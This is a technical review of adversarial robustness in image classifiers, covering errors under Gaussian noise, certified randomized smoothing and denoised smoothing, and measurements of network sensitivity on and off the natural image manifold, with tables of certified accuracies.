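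Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used a 200-step PGD attack to estimate the median distance from a copy to the nearest error. All five networks came close to the theoretical maximum for this distance. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by reducing the number of errors in noise.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and it measures that distance from a noisy copy that, in the example, is already 5.5 away from the clean photograph. It shows that a network with many errors in noise must have errors close to its noisy images. It does not show that a network with few errors in noise is safe, which the argument needs.

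That claim is false in general, because an error region can come very close to an image and still be too narrow for random noise to hit. Suppose an image enters an error region only if it moves more than 0.01 in each of 100 independent directions. The nearest error is then 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 from the original. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image more than 0.01 in any one of these directions with probability 0.46, but in all 100 with probability 0.46¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. No practical test with random noise would find such an error. From that error rate, the linear formula would put the nearest error at about 1.2, twelve times too far away. The measurements suggest that networks mostly lack such regions near their images, but a single one would be enough for an attacker to exploit.

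### Errors that remain after training on noise

Networks trained on noisy images still make many errors on new noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15. It labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. It had in effect memorised the training images under noise without learning to recognise unfamiliar ones equally well. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. For comparison, a normally trained network labels about 95% of clean test images correctly.

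These figures fall far short of what adversarial robustness would require. A linear classifier would need an error rate of at most 1% at σ ≈ 0.21 to have no errors within an L2 distance of 0.5. Ford and colleagues found that errors were spread across many images, so a few very bad ones do not explain the average accuracy. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. For those images, the formula gives a distance of at most 0.31 to the nearest error.

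Tolerance of noise was also narrower than one would expect from the accuracy figures. After noise training, Inception v3 correctly labelled 57% of ImageNet images under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It correctly labelled only 10% in the published files, which hold the same noisy images after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and the compression was not chosen to cause errors, but it removed most of the benefit of noise training.

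### A test for defences, and an exception

Accuracy in noise is useful for checking defences because measuring it requires no gradient. Some defences stop PGD without removing any errors. They round, compress or randomly resize the image before classifying it, so the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way and PGD fails. An attacker who does not rely on that gradient can still find the errors.

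Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy in Gaussian noise of several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. None was more accurate than an undefended network. A noise test before publication would have easily exposed the problem. The test is not proof, however, because it relies on networks following the linear pattern.

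An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to that pattern. It resists small adversarial changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise with a probability of 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The likely reason is that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so a network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. With a cut-off at 0.5, changing a black pixel by less than 0.5 has no effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the cut-off, and pepper noise changes pixels outright. A network can therefore resist adversarial changes within one size limit without being robust to noise, and judging this network by the noise test would have wrongly suggested that it lacked adversarial robustness.

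### Randomized smoothing

There is one way to turn accuracy in noise into guaranteed protection. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any network *f*, the base classifier, and build a second classifier *g* from it. For an image *x*, the smoothed classifier *g* outputs the label that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of *x*. Certification works as follows:

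1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run *f* on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a value *p* that the candidate's true probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the label with a certified radius; otherwise abstain.

The certified radius is

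$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and *g* gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance *R* of *x*. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99. Then *R* = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. At ImageNet's resolution, the noise used to establish this radius has a typical length of about 194.

If μ is the remaining probability, 1 − *p*, this is once more the formula for a linear classifier. The proof explains why it now holds for every network. Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. Of all the base classifiers that give the candidate label to a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x*, the one that does worst on noisy copies of *x* + δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier the candidate's share drops to

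$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than *R*. Every other base classifier does at least as well. A version of the formula that also uses the runner-up's probability gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound for the leading label and p_B an upper bound for any other. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, this version can certify an image even when the leading label wins less than half the votes. With shares of 45% and 10% and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.29.

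The guarantee applies to *g*, the averaged classifier. The theorem's only assumption about *f* is about how it labels noisy copies, so *f* on its own may be as vulnerable as any other network. For example, an attacker who moves an image a distance of 0.1, just inside the narrow error region described above, fools a single run of *f*. But if *g* adds fresh noise with σ = 0.1 to the perturbed image, only about one copy in 2¹⁰⁰ stays inside the region, so the vote is unaffected. Smoothing thus supports a conditional version of step 4, in which accuracy in noise protects against small perturbations if the system classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. A network that classifies each image once, as networks on the corruption benchmarks do, gets no such guarantee.

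The smoothed classifier also has practical weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can also make a system that uses few copies abstain most of the time by pushing an image close to a tie between two labels, which is possible even within the certified radius.

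### From noise training to denoising

A certificate is only useful if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images, and ordinary networks are not. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, and the smoothed classifier correctly labeled 49% of ImageNet test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. This share, called the certified accuracy, fell to 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, confirm on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training.

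Denoised smoothing avoids this by removing the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing Gaussian noise, with a standard classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Neither model was retrained. For each noisy copy, the method finds the diffusion step with a matching noise level, the diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single step, and the classifier labels that estimate. Certification then proceeds as before, with the denoiser and classifier together as *f*.

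Denoising images with a single diffusion step before classifying them raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, from a previous best of 57%. Running the full many-step diffusion process gave lower accuracy, probably because each step adds fresh noise and destroys some information about the original image. The denoiser moves images back towards the manifold, but it doesn't change how the classifier itself responds to off-manifold changes. Diffusion purification can also be used without certification, but then there is no proof of robustness.

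*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of averaging after the denoiser and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. The denoiser still misjudges some of the noise, so its outputs differ from the clean photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searched for the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising and trained the classifier on the resulting images. It reports new best certified accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

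*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addressed the choice of noise level, σ. Stronger noise can certify larger radii, but it reduces accuracy and certifies fewer images. The system uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image and another to label it. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so an attacker cannot gain by changing the chosen noise level. On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at a radius of 2, compared with 64.4% and 0% for a single noise level of 0.5. The dual system covers a wider range of radii, but it doesn't beat the best single noise level at each radius.

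Another approach certifies the network itself. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to two billion parameters whose output never changes by more than the input does. The gap between the class scores then gives a safe radius from a single run, without noise, voting or a margin of statistical error. Their best ImageNet network had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1 and an accuracy of only 41.0% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, their largest network had an accuracy of 92.7% on clean images and a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, whereas Carlini and colleagues had certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

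| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Denoising and local smoothing (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | 53.0% | – |
| Dual smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Network with bounded output change (Hu and colleagues) | – | 22.4% | – | – |

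These are certified accuracies on ImageNet. The first two rows use the best noise level for each radius, while dual smoothing uses one system for all radii.

Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with about a tenth of the computation and no noise training. Their method replaces the noisy runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as linear around each image. The original theorem holds however irregular the network is, but a certificate based on a linear approximation could miss the irregularities that an attacker exploits. Lin and colleagues' figures therefore do not belong in the same table as those for standard smoothing.

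### How far certified radii reach

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that smoothing can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound *p* is only about 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses Cohen and colleagues' radius formula with 10,000 copies at this noise level, so its radius cannot exceed 0.80.

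Stronger noise raises the largest radius that can be certified, but too much of it makes the image unrecognisable. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses simple decision regions and shows that the certified radius first grows with σ and then shrinks to zero, because most noisy copies land outside the region. For a bounded region, the largest achievable radius also falls as the number of dimensions rises. Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer for photographs. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under stronger noise, and σ can rise with resolution.

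In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that training methods which increase the average certified radius do so mainly by increasing it on easy images, and consistently make models less robust on hard ones. They achieved the best average on CIFAR-10 partly by discarding hard images from training.

The certified radii are also small compared with the usual attacks. An L2 perturbation of size 1 on ImageNet, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, changes each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Covering every perturbation within the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per colour value requires a certified L2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the dual-smoothing system from 2025 certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 test images. Covering the same limit at ImageNet's resolution would require a radius of about 12.2, four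 times the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues reported a result.

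## Networks measured along and away from the natural image manifold

Accuracy in Gaussian noise does not show the directions in which a network is sensitive, so a direct test of step 2 has to measure sensitivity on and off the manifold separately. Srinivas and colleagues did this for networks trained on noisy images and for networks trained with three other methods that reduce sensitivity to small changes.

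They aimed to explain perceptually aligned gradients. The input gradient has one number per colour value, so one can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network the picture looks like noise, but for an adversarially trained network it often shows the outline of the object. Repeatedly changing an image along such a network's gradient for the class "dog" can produce a crude picture of a dog. These networks had only learned to classify, so it was unclear why their gradients contained so much information about what objects look like.

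Srinivas and colleagues propose that the gradients of robust networks lie approximately along the manifold. If so, a small step along the gradient leads from one natural image to another, and the difference between them looks like part of a picture.

### The definition and the theorem

Take a network with a single output *f*, such as the score for one class, and an image *x*. Draw random noise *u* and call its off-manifold part *u*_off. The network is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

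$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho$$

The denominator of ρ is the mean squared change in the output when the whole noise vector is added. The numerator is the mean squared change when the on-manifold part of the noise is left out. If ρ is close to zero, almost all of the noise's effect comes from its small on-manifold part.

For Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side becomes equal to a property of the input gradient ∇*f*:

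$$\frac{\|\nabla f-P\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A very small *u* changes the output by ∇*f*·*u*. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the mean square of this change is σ²‖∇*f*‖². If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, it acts only on the off-manifold part of the gradient, and the mean square is σ²‖∇*f* − P∇*f*‖². Dividing the second mean square by the first cancels σ² and gives the share of the gradient's squared length that is off-manifold. A network is therefore off-manifold robust to small noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

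The ratio is defined using random noise, but it also applies to attacks. The most effective small perturbation follows the gradient, so an attacker restricted to off-manifold directions has to follow the gradient's off-manifold part. This changes the output √ρ times as much as the unrestricted attack, where ρ is the exact ratio. The restricted attack has 10% of the full effect at ρ = 0.01 and 71% at ρ = 0.5. However, the ratio also falls when a network becomes more sensitive along the manifold, which doesn't weaken an off-manifold attack.

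The equality holds only for small noise, because a larger step at right angles to a curved manifold may land on another part of it, where the output should differ. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the equality to extend to somewhat larger noise.

### What an ideal classifier ignores

A Bayes optimal classifier computes the correct probability of each class from the true probability of the image within each class. No classifier can be more accurate on average. Srinivas and colleagues asked which changes to an image would leave such a classifier's output unchanged. If images lay exactly on the manifold, the class probabilities would be undefined off it, so they assumed a slightly blurred distribution that gives every point in pixel space some probability.

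They also split each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels whose content is statistically independent of the label, and the signal is the rest. If photographs of cats and dogs have the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Some datasets have no distractor in this sense. MNIST digits have an empty background, and in a collection with many classes the background is usually somewhat predictive of the label.

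Their second theorem is that the input gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold, which contains only the variations of the signal. It follows from writing out the gradient for class *i*:

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

Each gradient on the right is the direction in which the image becomes a more probable member of some class. These directions lie along the manifold, so their combination does too. The distractor contributes the same vector to each gradient, and these contributions cancel because the probabilities p(y=j|x) sum to one. The ideal classifier therefore ignores off-manifold changes and some on-manifold ones, such as replacing a lawn behind the dog with a carpet.

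For an image slightly off the manifold, the direction in which probability rises points partly back towards the manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) shows that this part of the direction also cancels if the images of every class scatter around the manifold in the same way. If the classes scatter differently, for instance because the photographs of one class came from a noisier camera, off-manifold changes carry information about the label and even an ideal classifier would use them.

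A network can be accurate even if its gradient does not always lie along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional manifold, a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for about half its length and perpendicular to it for the rest. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. A small network that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first axis. The gradient therefore lies exactly along the manifold for almost half of the data points and perpendicular to it for almost half. The example also shows that a direction that is off-manifold at one point of a curved manifold can separate the classes elsewhere, so a network that ignored it everywhere would lose accuracy.

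### Noise training in a linear model

Srinivas and colleagues give two reasons why noise training should flatten the output mainly off the manifold. The first is the familiar trade-off: telling the classes apart requires sensitivity along the manifold but not off it. For a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, one can write it as

$$\ell+\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2=\underbrace{\ell+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}}f\|^2}_{\text{on the manifold}}+\underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2}_{\text{off the manifold}}$$

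Here ℓ is the classification loss on the training images and λ is the strength of the penalty. The split assumes that a network can independently adjust its behaviour on and off the manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous theory for real networks.

For a linear model, their second reason, one can work out the effect exactly. Let the output be *w*·*x*, where *w* is a list of weights, and train it to predict *y* by minimising the squared error. Adding Gaussian noise *u* to the training inputs changes the expected error to

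$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+u)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The extra term is weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. Now choose coordinates that average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the data along one of them. If the best weight without noise is *w\**, training with noise minimises *s*²(*w* − *w\**)² + σ²*w*² for that coordinate, which gives

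$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,w^*$$

With σ = 0.1, a direction in which the data vary strongly (*s* = 1) keeps 99% of its weight, one with *s* = 0.2 keeps 80%, and one with *s* = 0.05 keeps only 20%, however useful it was for prediction. If the data do not vary at all in a direction, its weight goes to zero. Without noise or weight decay, that weight does not affect the training error, so training leaves it at its random initial value.

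Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in simple neural networks. They considered networks with one hidden layer, trained only that layer's weights, and assumed that the data fill a flat subspace. The weights at right angles to the subspace keep their initial values. With high probability, the off-manifold part of the gradient then has a length of at least

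$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2d}}$$

where *a* is the share of hidden units that respond to the image, ℓ is now the number of empty directions and *d* is the number of all directions. If half the units respond and nearly all directions are empty, the bound is about 0.5. When the empty directions also far outnumber the hidden units, a single off-manifold direction is enough to flip the label of any image, provided that enough of the right hidden units respond to it. Only the required length differs between images, and for those the network classifies least confidently it is much shorter than the image vector itself.

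Weight decay shrinks these leftover weights by a constant factor at every training step. If each step removes 0.005% of a weight, 80,000 steps leave about 2% of it. Starting from smaller weights has a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and attacked them both within and off the data subspace. With smaller initial weights in the first layer, attacks off the subspace needed larger perturbations, while those within it needed nearly the same size as before.

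Leftover initial weights cannot fully explain adversarial examples, though. Image classifiers are routinely trained with weight decay, which shrinks those weights, and attackers still fool them easily. Real photographs also leave few directions completely empty. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 directions for 95%. The last 5% is spread over the remaining 2,856. If each colour value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, the average *s* in those directions is about 0.06, so noise with σ = 0.1 would leave roughly a quarter of their weight. Many of these directions contain variance because the manifold is curved, and a 20-dimensional surface can bend through hundreds of other dimensions.

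The linear model thus supports a weaker version of step 2. The less the images vary in a direction compared with the noise, the more noise training reduces the model's weight on that direction. It suppresses a faint but informative texture almost as strongly as a meaningless pattern of the same size, and it leaves some weight on any direction in which photographs vary at all.

### Three regimes of robustness

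Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods: a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, a penalty on the change in the output when noise is added, ordinary noise augmentation, and adversarial training with an L2 limit. They call the noise augmentation randomized smoothing, although their training involves no vote over predictions for noisy copies of an image. They varied the strength of each method from almost nothing to far too much.

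The researchers estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each image into 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. Small changes to these numbers alter the reconstruction in 128 independent directions, which the researchers treated as the on-manifold directions at that image. This estimate is generous compared with the roughly 20 dimensions mentioned earlier, so some directions counted as on-manifold here would be off-manifold under a stricter estimate. The researchers then drew random noise, projected it onto either the tangent space or the directions perpendicular to it, and measured how far a perturbation of fixed L2 length moved the vision model's output.

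Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. Srinivas and colleagues call this weak robustness. These networks are accurate on clean images, so a network can evidently reach that accuracy without discounting off-manifold changes.

As the robustness training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, until off-manifold sensitivity was the lower of the two. In this second regime, called Bayes-aligned robustness, the networks were still accurate and behaved more like the ideal classifier. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. This is called excessive robustness, in which the network no longer responds enough to differences between classes.

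The pattern was similar across training methods, including noise augmentation. This is the best direct evidence for step 2, because it shows that training on noisy images can flatten a real network's output off the manifold without flattening it along the manifold. The order of events also fits the two-part penalty explanation, which predicts that on-manifold sensitivity is hard to remove.

The gradients changed from regime to regime. Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which the image becomes more probable. The two were most visually similar at intermediate strengths, and the same was true on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, they used existing adversarially trained networks, and the more robust networks also had more natural-looking gradients. But they measured on- and off-manifold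 sensitivity only on CIFAR-10.

A further experiment compared the effects of adding noise to a digit or to a distractor. Each image contained an MNIST digit with the letter "A" placed at random above or below it. The letter was always the same, so it carried no information about the digit. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

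This supports the idea that robust training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant parts of the picture. It is weaker evidence about the manifold, because random noise on a digit is also nearly all off-manifold, yet the network reacts more strongly to it than to noise elsewhere in the image. An attacker can exploit this by putting the perturbation on the object the network has to recognise.

### Equal lengths and unequal numbers of directions

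The CIFAR-10 comparison gave on- and off-manifold perturbations the same length, whereas the formal definition keeps the two parts of the noise at their natural lengths. This difference matters a great deal for adversarial noise because a random on-manifold perturbation is spread over 128 directions, while an equally long off-manifold one is spread over the other 2,944 and so has a much smaller component along any single steep direction.

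Let *r* be the network's sensitivity to random off-manifold perturbations divided by its sensitivity to on-manifold ones of equal length. In the linear approximation, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length is

$$\rho=\frac{2944\,r^2}{2944\,r^2+128}$$

The table shows what this implies for an attacker who may use only off-manifold directions.

| Relative sensitivity to random off-manifold perturbations (*r*) | Off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length (ρ) | Effect of the best off-manifold attack, compared with an unrestricted one |
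|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 43% |

A network that is half as sensitive to off-manifold perturbations as to on-manifold ones looks clearly off-manifold robust in the experiment, but 85% of its gradient's squared length still points off the manifold. Off-manifold sensitivity has to drop to about a fifth of on-manifold sensitivity before the gradient is evenly divided between the two sets of directions. With a 20-dimensional manifold, it would have to drop to about a twelfth. At *r* = 1, where the two sensitivities are equal, the gradient is only as well aligned with the manifold as a randomly chosen vector.

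The absolute fall in off-manifold sensitivity is more encouraging than the comparison with on-manifold sensitivity. For small perturbations, the response to random off-manifold noise is proportional to the length of the gradient's off-manifold part, so training that halves this response also halves the effect of the best off-manifold attack. But that attack starts out about 54 times (√2,944) as effective as random noise of the same length, so it may remain dangerous even after a large reduction. The proportionality also fails for perturbations long enough that the gradient changes along them. Srinivas and colleagues compared the two kinds of sensitivity using random perturbations, so they may have missed steep off-manifold directions.

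Bordt and colleagues projected the gradient onto the manifold's tangent space and recorded the projection's length as a fraction of the gradient's length. For a random vector, this fraction is about √(*k*/*d*), where *k* is the manifold's dimension and *d* is the number of colour values. In one of their datasets, generated MNIST-like digits lie on a known 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions. The tangent space is therefore known exactly, and the random baseline is about 0.1. The average fraction on this dataset was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one.

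Since squared lengths add up, a fraction of 0.68 means that about 46% of the gradient's squared length is on-manifold and 54% is off-manifold, even after adversarial training had greatly improved the gradient's alignment. Random off-manifold noise would change this network's output only about a ninth as much as equally long on-manifold noise, but an attacker confined to off-manifold directions would achieve about 73% of the effect of an unrestricted attack.

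For CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder with 144 dimensions and a VGG16, an older convolutional network, with an accuracy of 94.1%. On the images in their user study, the on-manifold part of the gradient averaged 0.27 of its full length. That is about 7% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 5% for a random vector. By this measure, a standard network is slightly less sensitive per direction off the manifold than on it, which conflicts with what Srinivas and colleagues later found. The conflict may come from the different architectures or from the images, since Bordt and colleagues trained and tested their network on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which lose some of the fine detail of the originals. Either way, around 90% or more of a standard network's gradient, by squared length, points off the manifold.

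They also found that, on the generated digits, the gradient began training no better aligned with the manifold than a random vector, quickly turned towards it, and then turned away as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline. Alignment also worsened when they enlarged the same digits from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds off-manifold directions without changing the manifold. CIFAR-10 images are also 32 by 32, so results from them may be too optimistic for images of ordinary size.

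### Noise, other corruptions and later work

Srinivas and colleagues tested only one kind of corruption training, noise augmentation. Their result is therefore weak evidence about networks that get their ImageNet-C scores from AugMix, DeepAugment or a larger collection of photographs. The theory also gives less reason to expect flattening in those networks, because it relies on noise in every direction.

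*DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, treats mild blur, JPEG compression and resampling as movements mostly along the manifold, since ordinary cameras and software produce them. It treats pixelation and strong defocus as movements mostly away from the manifold. If this geometric interpretation, which is not a measurement, is right, a network could become robust to the milder corruptions by learning only on-manifold variation.

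Training noise can also reduce a network's sensitivity along the manifold instead of away from it. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) projected Gaussian training noise onto the tangent space and, in other versions, moved the training points along the curved surface itself. This improved generalisation on highly curved manifolds. But such noise penalises only on-manifold sensitivity, so it does not train a network to ignore off-manifold changes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) applies the idea to certification. It adds noise in proportion to how much an image's nearest neighbours vary in each direction, which puts very little noise in off-manifold directions. Because a certified radius grows with the noise level, the resulting guarantee covers almost no distance off the manifold. Whether a network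 discounts off-manifold changes thus depends on how the training noise is distributed across directions, so robustness to "noise" in general is too vague a property for step 2.

Other recent work uses the link between robustness and gradient direction without testing it further. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find visible, meaningful changes that alter a prediction. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that reconstruct training images from a classifier. It averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, which suppresses their off-manifold part and improves the reconstructions. Bordt and colleagues had earlier found that the same kind of averaging improved alignment on all six of their datasets. As in randomized smoothing, however, only the average improves,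 and the network's gradient at a single image does not change.

Random perturbations miss the directions in which a network is most easily fooled, and the most detailed recent measurements are of these directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For a normally trained network, even the fiftieth perturbation was too small to notice. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, and the training method mattered far more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images.

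Paiton and colleagues did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions, but counting dimensions gives a lower limit on the number of off-manifold directions. If the manifold has 20 dimensions at an image, a 50-dimensional space of perturbations must contain at least 30 independent directions that are entirely off-manifold. If the manifold has 128 dimensions, as in the autoencoder, there may be no such directions.

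## Whether adversarial perturbations leave the natural image manifold

Step 3 of the argument is that adversarial noise is mostly off-manifold. This is plausible because almost every direction in pixel space is off-manifold. But it would be of little use if attackers could find errors just as easily along the manifold, or if adversarial noise consisted of patterns that networks need to classify ordinary photographs.

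### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, so that they could measure how far adversarial examples lie from it. The dataset, FONTS, contains 28-by-28-pixel images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image. They attacked their networks with PGD, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then adjusted the six numbers to find the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image.

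The point on the manifold closest to an adversarial image was almost always the original image, so the researchers concluded that the perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with no known manifold, they approximated the manifold with the flat space spanned by an image's 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

Random noise would have given nearly the same result. In 784 dimensions, a random vector has on average about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace and 99.6% outside a six-dimensional one. The measurements therefore support step 3 as a description of where perturbations point, but they don't show that networks are especially vulnerable off the manifold.

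In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele also give a theoretical reason to expect adversarial perturbations to be perpendicular to the manifold. If a network classifies every nearby image on the manifold correctly and confidently, its loss, the error that training minimises, is almost constant there. The gradient of the loss then has no component along the manifold, so it must be either perpendicular to the manifold or zero. It would be zero if the network ignored off-manifold changes. The proof therefore explains the direction of perturbations when a network is vulnerable, but not why the network is vulnerable.

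### A boundary that runs along the manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers an explanation for adversarial examples in which the decision boundary lies very close to the image manifold and almost parallel to it. People usually picture the boundary as a wall that cuts across the manifold between clusters of images.

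"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" illustrates natural images as a flat sheet halfway up a cube. Before training, the network's decision boundary passes through the cube at random. Training pulls the boundary towards the sheet wherever it is on the wrong side of an image, until it lies close to the whole sheet. The boundary then bends slightly to form dimples, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Dimples are easier to form than a vertical boundary that winds between intermingled classes, and the network can keep them shallow by making its output change steeply in the vertical direction. As a result, every image is only a short vertical step from the boundary.

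The dimpled manifold model explains why a perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole looks like noise and not like anything green. The perturbation moves the image straight off the natural image manifold, at right angles to the direction of real guacamole pictures. The model also suggests why adversarial training reduces accuracy. The dimples in the decision boundary must become deeper, which makes the boundary bend more sharply, and it may miss small clusters of images.

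Shamir and colleagues tested the model on artificial data. They turned lists of 128 numbers into images of 3,072 values, trained networks to separate two classes, and took one attack step from each image. A random vector would have about 20% of its length along the manifold of these images. When the manifold was curved, the attack steps had only about 3% or 6% of their length along it, depending on the formula that generated the images, so they pointed off the manifold more than random vectors would.

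When the manifold was flat, the adversarial steps lay almost entirely within it. This result fits poorly with the later proof by Melamed and colleagues that a network stays sensitive to perturbations off a flat subspace because training leaves part of the initial weights unchanged. The result may therefore depend on the initial weights or on weight decay.

For real images, they estimated the manifold with autoencoders. They projected ordinary PGD perturbations onto it, and also ran attacks that had to stay on or off its local flat approximation. The table gives the full length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. It also gives the distance each restricted attack needed, as a multiple of the distance needed without the restriction.

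| Dataset | Whole length over on-manifold length | Same ratio for a random vector | Distance needed on the manifold | Distance needed off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7.00 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.90 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5.50 | 6.48 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

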